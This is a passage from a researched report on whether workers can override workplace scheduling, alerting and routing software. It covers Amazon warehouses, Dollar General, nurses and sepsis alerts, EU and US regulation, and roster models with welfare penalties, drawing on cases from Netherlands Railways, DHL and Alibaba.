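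The managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume, pulled people away from urgent work and stopped them from reassigning idle workers. One said that the software's staffing changes left packages circling the building instead of going through the first time. Another asked whether the software understood that Henry, at six foot three and 250 pounds, was "way better at chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and less than 100 pounds. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes this message in English. The message comes closest to a welfare concern, because a physically demanding task could injure Henrietta, but the manager's point was that Henry would do it better. The published messages are mostly about keeping packages moving, so the case shows how an employer responds to overrides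 in general.

Amazon's planners treated the overrides as a reason for tighter control. They intended to track manual changes more closely and then limit how far managers could depart from the tool's recommendations, which were advisory at the time. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to one document, and one of the planners' measures of success for that year was a drop in manual interventions.

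Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said it was piloting the tool at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said the quotations came from an early planning document and a channel where a handful of managers gave feedback, and that neither reflected how the system now worked. Managers could well have had the final say during the pilot while planners hoped to limit it later. The documents are good evidence of what those planners wanted, but they don't establish what Amazon later did.

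### Local judgment or spare labor?

The managers may have seen things on the warehouse floor that the software missed, but they may also have been keeping workers they didn't need. Amazon's documents stated that some sites had too many staff and that managers had disguised the extra hours in the records. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers distrusted recommendations that seemed to threaten their own area's productivity. A manager judged on one area has a reason to keep a spare worker there even when another area needs that person more.

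Spare labor isn't always waste, however. Suppose one worker handles packages that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. In the simplest queueing model, if the worker is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average number of packages waiting is

ρ² / (1 − ρ).

A worker who is busy 80% of the time has about three packages waiting on average, while one who is busy 95% of the time has 18. A manager who has watched such a backlog build up will want some slack, which also gives a tired worker time to drink some water or slow down. Software that counts every idle minute as a loss will minimize that slack. But the manager sees only one queue, and the spare worker might do more good at another station where 18 packages are waiting.

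Amazon could find out which explanation is right by checking what happened after each override. If a manager refused to release three people during a dip and package volume recovered ten minutes later, the manager was right. If the three stood idle for an hour while another area fell behind, Amazon had a good case for moving them. The published accounts don't include this information.

According to one planning document, Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. This is partly true, but a randomized trial like the one suggested earlier for hospital wards would measure accuracy with enforcement at only some sites.

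In spring 2019, Amazon executives told managers at its BFI4 warehouse to rely on AutoFlow, a program that issued new staffing recommendations every 15 minutes. BloombergQuint reports that managers could override it if they saw something go wrong, but that Amazon mostly told them not to. Shobe, who ran the shipping department, recalled that the early message was to "let the train run into the wall" so that the developers could learn from it. Shobe believed the team would have done better than the software.

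These managers had formal authority to override the program but were not supposed to use it. Amazon had a sensible reason, since developers can't fix a fault if skilled managers keep correcting it before anyone notices. But the people on the warehouse floor had to work through the failures in the meantime. One of the program's early faults was overreacting to modest changes, and managers were still complaining about that in 2026.

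### When a target rules out the override

A manager with full permission to edit a schedule may still be unable to add anyone to it. *Consumer Redlining and the Reproduction of Inequality at Dollar General* (Vargas, 2021) draws on six months of work as a sales associate at the American discount chain, 50 interviews, and visits to the 18 other stores in the district. A program called Atlas set each store's weekly limit on labor hours and produced a schedule to match. Managers who scheduled more paid hours than Atlas allowed risked sanctions from their superiors. Store managers were the only salaried employees in their stores, and the company expected them to fill any gaps themselves.

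Suppose a manager wants a second person in the store for the last four hours on two evenings, so that nobody has to close alone. That takes eight hours of labor. The manager can take the hours from another shift, exceed the limit and risk a reprimand, or stay late twice without extra pay. If the manager stays, the override protects the clerk but adds to the manager's own work. The store still keeps to its hours, so head office can't tell from the payroll figures that Atlas allowed too few.

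Customers are put at risk as well. Vargas was serving a long line at the register when a customer warned that someone might slip on spilled detergent. Nobody was free to mop it up until Vargas could leave the register 20 minutes later.

Even the managers didn't fully understand how Atlas calculated their hours, which made the figure hard to challenge. Vargas found that the three worst-kept stores in the district were in the areas with the most Black residents, and that Atlas appeared to leave stores in the poorest neighborhoods especially short of staff. Evidence from one district can't show how common this was across more than 16,000 stores. The company's rules mattered as much as the software, because another employer could have used the same program and let managers exceed the limit for safety reasons.

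Individual workers face a similar problem when their employer measures their pace. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 Amazon warehouse workers and observed workers' online communities as part of two years of research. They found that the labor the system tracked could differ from the labor people did, and that somebody then had to resolve the difference. For example, if a worker who normally scans 100 items an hour stops for ten minutes to help a colleague who feels faint, the system records 83 items for that hour. This counts against the worker unless a manager corrects the record or accepts the explanation. Cheon and Erickson cite earlier research on warehouses where managers used such scores as grounds for sanctions or dismissal.

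Some workers respond with informal tactics, which they call "tricks". Cheon and Erickson compare these with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw in a factory, where workers gained some satisfaction and sense of control while still serving the employer's aims. A hidden workaround may give one person relief for one shift, but it leaves the target unchanged and hides from the employer how long the work really takes.

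### Pressure on nurses to follow alerts

Nurses face this kind of pressure from clinical alerts, which aren't scheduling tools but are also used to direct staff. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, was helping in an emergency department when an AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

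This was a welfare override based on something Hart could see and the alert did not reflect. It worked partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. Hart could decide what he himself did, but only by defying a direct order.

As with dispatchers, unequal blame can discourage nurses from overriding, even when the override is much safer. Suppose that, in cases like the one a nurse is facing, following an alert leads to harm 10% of the time and overriding it leads to harm only 2% of the time. If the hospital blames the nurse six times as heavily for harm after an override, the nurse's expected blame is 20% higher for overriding (0.02 × 6 = 0.12) than for following the alert (0.10 × 1 = 0.10).

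| Choice | Chance of harm | Blame if harm occurs | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the alert | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Override it | 2% | 6 | 0.12 |

Overriding is five times safer for the patient but slightly worse for the nurse. A nurse who wants only to avoid blame will follow the alert whenever the ratio between the two kinds of blame exceeds the ratio between the two risks. Most nurses care about more than blame, as Hart's refusal shows. Following an alert doesn't always protect them, because a hospital may still hold them responsible for the result.

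Checking the software takes time, too. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false alarms, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. At that rate, a nurse who got 12 alerts in a shift and spent five minutes on each would spend half an hour on false alarms. The hospital's owner, Kaiser Permanente, said it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions. Mitchell's figure is one nurse's impression, and a policy of checking every alert may be right if the true ones are serious enough. But the checks take nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk.

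The right to review each decision is less useful when software issues decisions faster, because staff have less time for each one. At Amazon, a tool that rechecks staffing every three minutes could produce 200 recommendations in a ten-hour shift. A manager who spent one minute on each would use up a third of the shift.

Nurses who object can also get a reputation for being difficult. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health, questioned a wearable sensor called BioButton that sent vague alerts about patients' vital signs. She felt that managers saw nurses who raised such questions as resistant to technology. UC Davis dropped the device after a pilot of about a year, saying that its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses' union contract had allowed Beebe to ask for a formal discussion before the pilot began, but not to stop the pilot.

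### Access and fear of discipline

An override is also useless if nobody on duty can enter it. Amazon's managers had to ask a product manager, nurses at some HCA hospitals say they must send appeals about Timpani to Nashville, and Johnathon Ervin could not reach the office that wanted his drivers out in a storm. A central office can control access and still let someone on site make urgent changes, as long as it reviews those changes the next day.

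App-based drivers usually have the right to decline a job, but some are afraid to use it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research across a dozen countries in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In the organization's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The respondents may not be typical, but drivers can fear deactivation without knowing the exact rate, because losing an account for a few weeks can be far worse than one unpleasant journey.

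### Europe's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), protects the people who override software more explicitly than the other rules described here. It applies to digital labor platforms such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps. A platform must have enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job. In the example of the nurse and the alert, this kind of protection would reduce the 6 in the table.

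Drivers and couriers can't override an automated decision themselves, but they can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Only a human may suspend or close an account. These rights could help a driver who has lost work, but they are too slow to help a courier whom the app is sending into a storm.

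The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. However, this part covers only people who count as employees, and it doesn't explicitly give them a right to refuse a particular job. The ban on retaliation protects people who complain or use their rights under the directive. A driver whose rating falls after they refuse an unsafe ride might therefore have to rely on national safety law.

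Most of the workplaces discussed so far are outside its scope, because a platform is defined as providing a service at least partly at a distance, by electronic means and at a customer's request. A hospital that rosters its own nurses would not normally fit that definition, nor would a warehouse that moves its own staff between stations.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, that only four had done so. Simet and Bacciarelli had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia on December 1, and Haász (2026) adds Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels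 Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in most of the EU, someone who overrides a platform's software must still rely on older employment law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but a fine doesn't help anyone who has already lost a job. In 2025, the court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers.

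### The AI Act and data protection law

The AI Act applies more widely in ordinary workplaces than the platform directive does. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that allocates tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers. Employers who use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. National Law Review notes the similarity to the platform directive. But the AI Act's oversight duties don't include the directive's explicit protection from dismissal and discipline, so a manager could have the authority to reverse an output and still get a bad appraisal for doing so.

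These duties may not apply to some scheduling software, possibly including the program that gives Ana a second night in a row. A program that assigns shifts using only forecasts, qualifications and availability might not be allocating tasks by behavior or personal traits. A conventional optimizer that doesn't learn from data may not count as AI.

The duties aren't in force yet either. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The postponement didn't change the human oversight requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole law takes full effect.

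EU data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand that a human step in. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million under this law. Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and is appealing.

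In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." The law is less useful against a bad roster, because losing an account is clearly a significant effect but one extra night shift may not be. An employer can also avoid the restriction by having a manager genuinely review the decision, but the law gives that manager no special protection for disagreeing.

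### American state laws

American states have mostly taken other approaches. California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 2022, bars large warehouse employers from enforcing quotas that stop workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. Employers also may not punish workers for missing such quotas. New York has a similar law. These laws don't give workers the right to change the software's output, but workers can put a break ahead of the target with some protection. The laws don't cover hospitals or shops, and an exhausting quota that leaves time for breaks may still be legal.

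The most relevant state protection for nurses, a procedure called safe harbor, is older than the current software. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would violate the duty to keep patients safe can ask for a review by other nurses, and the employer may not retaliate. New Mexico passed its own version in 2019. The procedure could apply to an unsafe assignment whether a manager or a program produced it, but it mainly protects the nurse's job and license and doesn't add staff to the shift. Oregon's 2025 law on AI and nursing stops software from using the title of nurse but doesn't address who can overrule the software.

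California lawmakers also passed a broader bill in 2025, Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers and required a human reviewer for dismissals, but it wouldn't have given shift managers the right to change a roster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools.

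California's privacy regulations come closer to a test of whether staff can use their authority in practice. A human counts as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Businesses already using automated decision-making must comply by January 1, 2027. The regulations treat the assignment of work as a significant decision, but they let employers refuse workers an opt-out if the tool works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. They also don't protect the reviewer from a superior who dislikes the changes.

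### What HCA's nurses won in 2024

Union contracts can fill some of these gaps, because they can apply to one employer's software and come with a way to settle disputes. In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals in six states ratified three-year contracts with new language on AI (*Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2024). Their union, National Nurses United, said the language would ensure that nurses "have a say" in how the hospitals introduced such technology. HCA said it worked closely with doctors and nurses to develop technology and wanted clinicians to focus on patients.

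Staff who have a say in how a tool is introduced may still be unable to overrule it during a shift. The public statements don't mention a right for a nurse or ward manager to override anything, or protection for one who does. Union contracts usually let members challenge discipline through a grievance, which may give a nurse some security, but the 17 hospitals are only about 9% of the chain.

The contracts also don't seem to have settled who controls staffing. National Nurses United's April press release, *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), included complaints about central control and withheld information, and nurses were still raising them that autumn. If the union is right that information is being withheld, its members will find it hard to have a meaningful say.

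### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people often can't provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He found that the policies then legitimize flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm, point to the human who has the final say, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

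Green's argument about government applies to employers too. A company criticized for a bad roster can answer that managers make the final decisions, which may be formally true even if those managers lack the time or spare staff hours to change it. The override then protects the company more than the staff. It can also make the underlying fault seem less urgent, because the company can expect a conscientious manager to catch it.

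People do catch some serious errors. The hotline workers in Allegheny County investigated many reports even though the faulty tool had scored them too low, and Hart's refusal may have saved his patient from serious harm. Taking away their authority to override would not have fixed either system. Overrides can also expose a fault in the software. If managers on 40 wards keep removing the same pattern of shifts, the hospital has good evidence that it should change the program.

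Green would allow overrides, but before using an algorithm an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. The Platform Work Directive also requires evaluation, but platforms carry it out themselves, after a system is already in use. They must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and must change or abandon a system if necessary to prevent further violations of workers' rights.

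Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that require only a human reviewer. His test would require a hospital to show, before installing a roster program, that a manager with three hours a month to work on the schedule could find the shifts that needed changing and had enough staff to change them.

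## How can welfare be built into schedules and routes?

When managers keep making the same change to a program's schedules, the organization can add the missing need to the objective function or the constraints, as Netherlands Railways did after its crews went on strike over their duties. It can also use records of past changes to predict what staff will change and plan for it, as Alibaba did in a randomized experiment in its warehouses. However, the railway crews rejected a whole set of duties and the warehouse packers changed the size of boxes, so neither case involved individual welfare overrides.

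### A roster model with welfare terms

Let L be the payroll in dollars, R the number of short rests and B the number of broken requests. Let U be the difference in unpopular shifts between the nurse who works the most of them and the nurse who works the fewest. A program could look for the roster that minimizes

Z = L + 100R + 100B + 80U,

with the hard constraints that every shift has at least three nurses and that at least one of them is senior. Because L is in dollars, each penalty is a price. Here the hospital will pay up to $100 to prevent one short rest.

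Suppose a ward has already filled the junior places for a weekend and needs one senior nurse on each early and late shift. Its two senior nurses, Ana and Ben, can each work one shift a day and cost $360 a shift. A senior nurse from an agency costs $480. The late shifts are unpopular, and Ana has asked not to work late on Saturday. The gap between a late shift and an early one the next day counts as a short rest. The table shows the three best rosters, leaving out the junior nurses' pay, which is the same in every roster.

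| Roster | Saturday early | Saturday late | Sunday early | Sunday late | Payroll | Z if a short rest costs 100 | Z if it costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ana | $1,440 | 1,540 | 1,590 |
| 2 | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ben | $1,440 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 3 | Ana | Ben | Agency | Ana | $1,560 | 1,560 | 1,560 |

With a penalty of 100, the program chooses roster 1, and Ben works late on Saturday and early on Sunday. With a penalty of 150, it chooses roster 3, which gives Ben his rest but costs the ward $120 more for an agency nurse. The roster changes only when the penalty exceeds 120, so raising the penalty from 10 to 110 would have no effect.

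The choice of roster also depends on the other penalties. If U had a weight of 50 instead of 80, roster 2 would score 1,540 and beat roster 3. Roster 2 would remove the short rest without adding to payroll, but only by having Ben work both late shifts. Under roster 3, he would instead lose $360 in pay unless the ward found him another shift.

Research can help set these prices. In the Norwegian trial of longer rest between shifts, the reduction in sick leave was valued at about $620 per worker over five months. Workers had roughly seven fewer short rests in that time than they otherwise would have, so avoiding one was worth about $90. That alone wouldn't pay for the agency nurse, but it leaves out mistakes on the ward and how Ben feels on Sunday. The true reduction in sick leave may also be smaller than the trial's estimate.

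### Hard constraint or penalty?

The need for a senior nurse on every shift should be a hard constraint, like a legal limit on working hours, because no saving should outweigh it. A penalty is better for a need that sometimes has to go unmet, such as a request for Saturday evening off.

Hard constraints can rule out every roster. Suppose the hospital banned short rests, allowed each senior nurse only one late shift per weekend and couldn't find an agency nurse. Ana and Ben could not cover the four shifts, so the program would produce no roster, and somebody would have to decide by hand which rule to break. With penalties, the program would still produce a roster and show which need it had not met. A hospital can use both for the same need, for example by banning rests of less than nine hours and penalizing those between nine and eleven.

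In *Is Equality always desirable?*, Breugem, Dollevoet and Huisman (2017) present a model for railway crew rosters that requires a set level of fairness and then looks for the most attractive rosters that meet it. They found that pursuing fairness alone made rosters disproportionately less attractive, and that the most flexible employees bore most of the loss. A program can make rosters more equal without helping anyone, by making the good ones worse.

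### How a total can hide one person

The model above counts short rests across the whole ward, so R is 20 whether 20 nurses have one short rest each or one nurse has all 20. Minimizing R therefore does not favor the first roster. One remedy is to square each nurse's number of short rests and penalize the sum, which would be 20 for the first roster and 400 for the second. Another is to set a hard limit on short rests for each nurse.

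The strictest remedy is to rotate everyone through the same work. *The Fair Periodic Assignment Problem* (2025) studies how many more workers this takes in repeating schedules such as those of railways. Suppose an employer has two week-long on-call duties, one starting on Mondays and the other on Thursdays. Two people can cover them if each always does the same duty, but neither ever gets time off. If workers alternate between the duties, each has three days off after the Monday duty and four after the Thursday one. A full cycle then takes three weeks instead of two, so the employer needs three people.

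### A model for financial analysts

Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, protect the worst-off worker by multiplying scores instead of adding them. Their model shares out work among analysts who check trading data for errors before an asset manager publishes the value of its funds. Each analyst gets a score

s = c × p × t,

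where c is the analyst's probability of finishing the assigned tasks in time, with more weight on urgent ones. The average probability that a task reveals a real error is p, because the researchers assume that analysts find real errors rewarding and false alarms tedious. The last term, t, is how much the analyst likes those types of task, according to a questionnaire.

The program looks for the allocation with the highest product of all the analysts' scores. With two analysts, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a higher sum than 0.5 and 0.4 but a lower product (0.09 against 0.20), so the program would choose the second pair. It searches using a genetic algorithm, which starts with 500 random allocations and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones over 50 rounds.

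Duckworth and colleagues compared the program with two simulated managers, using 65 simulated tasks and ten simulated analysts. One manager gave each task to the analyst who was fastest at that type until that analyst was overloaded. The other gave everyone about the same number of tasks, regardless of length. With the program, the probability that all ten analysts would finish was at least ten million times higher. The program also narrowed the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated analyst.

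The factor of ten million is less impressive than it sounds, because it multiplies together the gains of ten analysts. If each analyst's chance of finishing rose from 10% to 50%, the chance that all ten finished would rise almost ten-millionfold, from one in ten billion to about one in a thousand. Real managers would probably also do better than the simulated ones, since few would ignore how long a task takes.

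The researchers developed this model using data from a large asset manager but, for privacy reasons, published only simulated results. Nobody measured whether real analysts were less stressed or stayed longer in their jobs. Two of the five authors work for OnCorps, the software vendor. The simulated workload was 1% to 10% more than the analysts had time for, so no way of sharing it out would have made it fit. The system is designed to warn managers of serious overload, but they would still have to drop tasks or find more people.

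### Netherlands Railways and the "Church Circles"

Netherlands Railways (NS) has used welfare rules in its crew schedules for more than twenty years. In 2001 its management planned to keep drivers and conductors on fewer routes and have them change trains only at their meal break, so that a late train would delay fewer others. Crews compared the new duties to going round and round the village church, called them "Church Circles", and went on strike.

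Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues (2004) report in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* that crews' main complaint was monotony. Crews also thought the duties unfair, because a few depots got most of the work on lines where passengers were often aggressive. The depot in The Hague, for instance, covered the whole line through Zoetermeer. Kroon and Fischetti (2000) had already called variation within each duty a key issue for whether crews would accept it, in *Crew Scheduling for Netherlands Railways*.

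An agreement in April 2001 let the new duties start that June but allowed the works council, which represents employees, to draft an alternative. According to Eurofound's *New agreement reached at Dutch railways* (2001), the alternative could not cost more and had to include measures against delays. Consultants and planners talked with 700 employees from every depot, then invited 300 randomly selected employees to a series of two-day conferences. Planners turned the preferences expressed there into settings for the scheduling program, TURNI, and brought the results back for discussion. This took hundreds of runs. TURNI had also produced the Church Circles, so the crews had rejected the rules rather than the optimizer.

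A duty is one day's work for a driver or conductor. TURNI generates millions of possible duties and chooses a set that minimizes

Σ cost(d) × x(d),

where x(d) is 1 if the program uses duty d and 0 if it doesn't. Every train trip must appear in at least one chosen duty. The new rules, called "Sharing Sweet & Sour", added constraints on each depot as a whole. Each depot must have a minimum number of routes, and there is a maximum share of its work that can be on lines with a lot of aggression. Other limits keep the depots' shares close together. The cost of a duty can also include penalties for dividing the work unfairly.

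To measure monotony, the planners defined repetition in duty as

number of routes in the duty / number of different routes in the duty.

A driver who works eight trips back and forth on one route scores 8, while one who works eight trips over four routes scores 2. The average had to stay below 2.7 for the whole railway and below 3.0 at each depot.

NS introduced the rules in December 2002. Abbink and colleagues report that crews were more motivated and that the share of trains on time rose from about 80% to 85%, although they also credit new trains and better track maintenance. In the 2004 timetable, work grew by 3.2% but the number of duties grew by only 1.2%, saving about 2%, or more than $7 million a year. Management gave up part of that saving to make the schedules more acceptable, which left $4.8 million.

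These savings are measured against the 2003 timetable, when the new rules were already in force, so they reflect better planning under those rules and don't show that fairness pays for itself. An added constraint can never reduce the lowest possible cost, and NS expected to save another 2.5% in 2005 by relaxing some of its constraints. One proposal was to cut the time for changing trains from 25 minutes to 20. Four of the five authors worked for the railway or for firms that supplied its software or advice.

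The rules caused other problems. Crews from elsewhere now had to face the aggression on the Zoetermeer line, although crews from The Hague still did most of the work there. Traffic controllers found the more varied duties harder to repair after a major disruption.

The rules also rely on averages. If four duties at a depot each have a repetition score of 2 and a fifth has a score of 6, the average of 2.8 is within the depot's limit, but one person still spends the day going back and forth. In *Railway crew planning with fairness over time*, van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman (2024) tested a method that applies the rules to each employee over time. It adds penalties to later schedules when an employee has had bad ones earlier. On real data from NS, the method satisfied the individual rules for 95.2% of employees on average. In the largest group they tested, which had 572 guards, that rate would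 leave about 27 people outside the rules, though the railway would know who they were.

The dispute came back in 2016 even with the rules in place, when crews stopped work at Amsterdam's central station because they feared that the next year's schedule would bring back the Church Circles. According to NL Times' *NS promises more work variety for train drivers, conductors* (2016), NS denied this but admitted that the schedule had too little variety and promised changes. That December, a DutchNews.nl headline announced another strike: *Train strike planned for Friday due to ‘monotonous’ work* (2016).

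### Learning routes from drivers

Consulting 700 people takes months, and drivers can't always explain what they know. Delivery firms have therefore tried to learn from the routes drivers take. Amazon's 2021 routing contest asked teams to predict the order in which experienced drivers had visited their stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final. Teams trained their programs on 6,112 past routes, and the organizers scored them on 3,072 others. Amazon hoped for routes that were safer and more satisfying for drivers as well as more efficient.

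The contest couldn't show how much the programs had learned from drivers. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* points out that Amazon's drivers start from a computed route and adjust it, but the organizers didn't release the computed routes. A program that predicted a route well may mostly have learned to imitate Amazon's software. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023), by another team, assumes that most drivers follow Amazon's navigation. That team's machine-learning models failed to beat a benchmark based on the shortest tour, and the team attributed this to having too few routes to learn from.

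A more transparent approach is to give past behavior a price, like the penalties in the roster model. *Learn global and optimize local* describes a program that chooses the order of delivery zones by combining travel time with what drivers did before, and then orders the stops within each zone. In a simplified version, the cost of going from one zone to another could be

t + λ(1 − q),

where t is the travel time in minutes, q is the share of past drivers who made that move, and λ is the price of departing from their habits. Suppose the next zone could be North, which is 10 minutes away and which 20% of drivers chose, or South, which is 14 minutes away and which 80% chose. With λ at 5, North costs 14 and South 15, so the program sends the driver north. With λ at 10, North costs 18 and South 16, so it sends the driver south, at a cost of four minutes. The firm can then ask whether the drivers'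 reason is worth four minutes. The contest didn't require teams to weigh this cost, an omission that *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* criticizes.

Deutsche Post DHL, the German postal and logistics company, learns which moves between stops are workable. Arikan and Witt, in *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post*, explain that experienced couriers know where to park, when to visit a business and which neighbors will take a parcel. They consider this knowledge almost impossible to collect, so their program infers it from past tours. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul say the method separates feasible moves from impossible ones. For example, if couriers never go directly between two addresses that look close on the map, a railway line or a locked gate may be in the way, and the program can avoid that move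 without anyone recording the obstacle.

DHL's purpose was largely to serve customers. Sal, Schmitt, Witt and colleagues (2023) wrote that live tracking and accurate delivery times depend on knowing the order in which a courier will make the deliveries. If couriers ignore the plan, DHL can't use it to tell customers when to be at home.

Departures also affect which plan is best. Suppose plan A takes 100 minutes if the driver follows it and plan B takes 108, and that either takes 130 if the driver abandons it. If drivers abandon A 60% of the time and B 10% of the time, the expected times are

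A: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 130 = 118 minutes

B: 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 130 = 110.2 minutes.

Plan B is better, although an ordinary optimizer would choose A. *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* (Dieter, Caron and Schryen) proposes a planning method that accounts for drivers' past behavior in this way.

### The box experiment at Alibaba

A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba provides the best evidence that predicting departures can work. Alibaba's software tells warehouse packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that this slowed them down.

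Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something that the software doesn't and has a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or doesn't want to follow the instructions exactly, perhaps because there are many items or they are awkwardly shaped. The original software aimed to fill each box as fully as possible, and packing a box that tightly can be hard work.

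The researchers used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and the new software recommended a larger box for those packages from the start. They then randomly assigned orders to the new software or the original. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a university summary by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022).

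| Packages likely to need a larger box | Original software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Workers switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | baseline | 4.5% shorter |

The summary gives slightly different rates, 30.1% and 24.5%, but nearly the same drop. The comparison covers all the packages the model picked out, including those that workers packed as instructed, so random assignment avoids the problem of comparing overridden cases with untouched ones.

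Out of 1,000 such packages, the new software prevented about 57 switches. If packing normally takes a minute, the software saved 45 minutes across all 1,000, or about 47 seconds for each switch prevented. That is nearly the time it takes to pack a whole box, so the larger boxes probably also made packing quicker for workers who would have struggled with the smaller one without switching.

About 70% of these packages would have stayed in the box that the original software recommended, so the new software used extra cardboard by giving many orders a larger box than they needed. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, a university news article, reported that the time savings outweighed the extra material and could be worth more than $2.6 million a year to Alibaba.

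The experiment measured time and switching but not strain, injuries or job satisfaction. Easier packing may well have spared the packers some frustration, but they may also have had to pack more boxes in the time saved. Two weeks was too short to show whether they would start to trust the new recommendations and stop checking them.

The two reasons for overriding a schedule suggest different remedies. If charge nurses change rosters because the software has no record of who has just returned from sick leave, the hospital should add that information. If a roster works only when everyone leaves exactly on time, the hospital should build in some slack.

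### Bad habits and tolerated hardship

A program that learns from staff can also learn their mistakes. A program that copied the Shanghai couriers, for example, would copy any impatience along with what they knew about parking and safety. Amazon graded the 6,112 training routes in its contest and rated only 2,718 as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low. Training only on the best routes would help, but a route with a good overall grade may still include bad choices.

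Treating hardship as a preference can make the hardship worse. Suppose a firm's drivers skip lunch because they are afraid of finishing late. A program trained on their routes would predict no lunch stop and might fill the time with more deliveries. The drivers would then have even less chance to stop, and the next batch of data would seem to confirm that they don't want to.

The roster model has the same weakness. If Ana stops making requests because the program keeps refusing them, B falls and the roster's score improves. Duckworth and colleagues' questionnaire asks analysts directly, which is better than guessing from their behavior, but the researchers adjust each analyst's answers to correct for optimism or pessimism. An analyst who finds every task miserable could look the same after this adjustment as one who enjoys them all.

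An employer can use some simple safeguards. It can set minimum breaks and rest as hard constraints before training a program on past behavior, so that the program can't learn to remove them. It can exclude routes on which drivers missed their breaks from the training data. It can also test a driver habit before adopting it, by planning some routes with it and some without, and comparing injuries and missed breaks as well as time.

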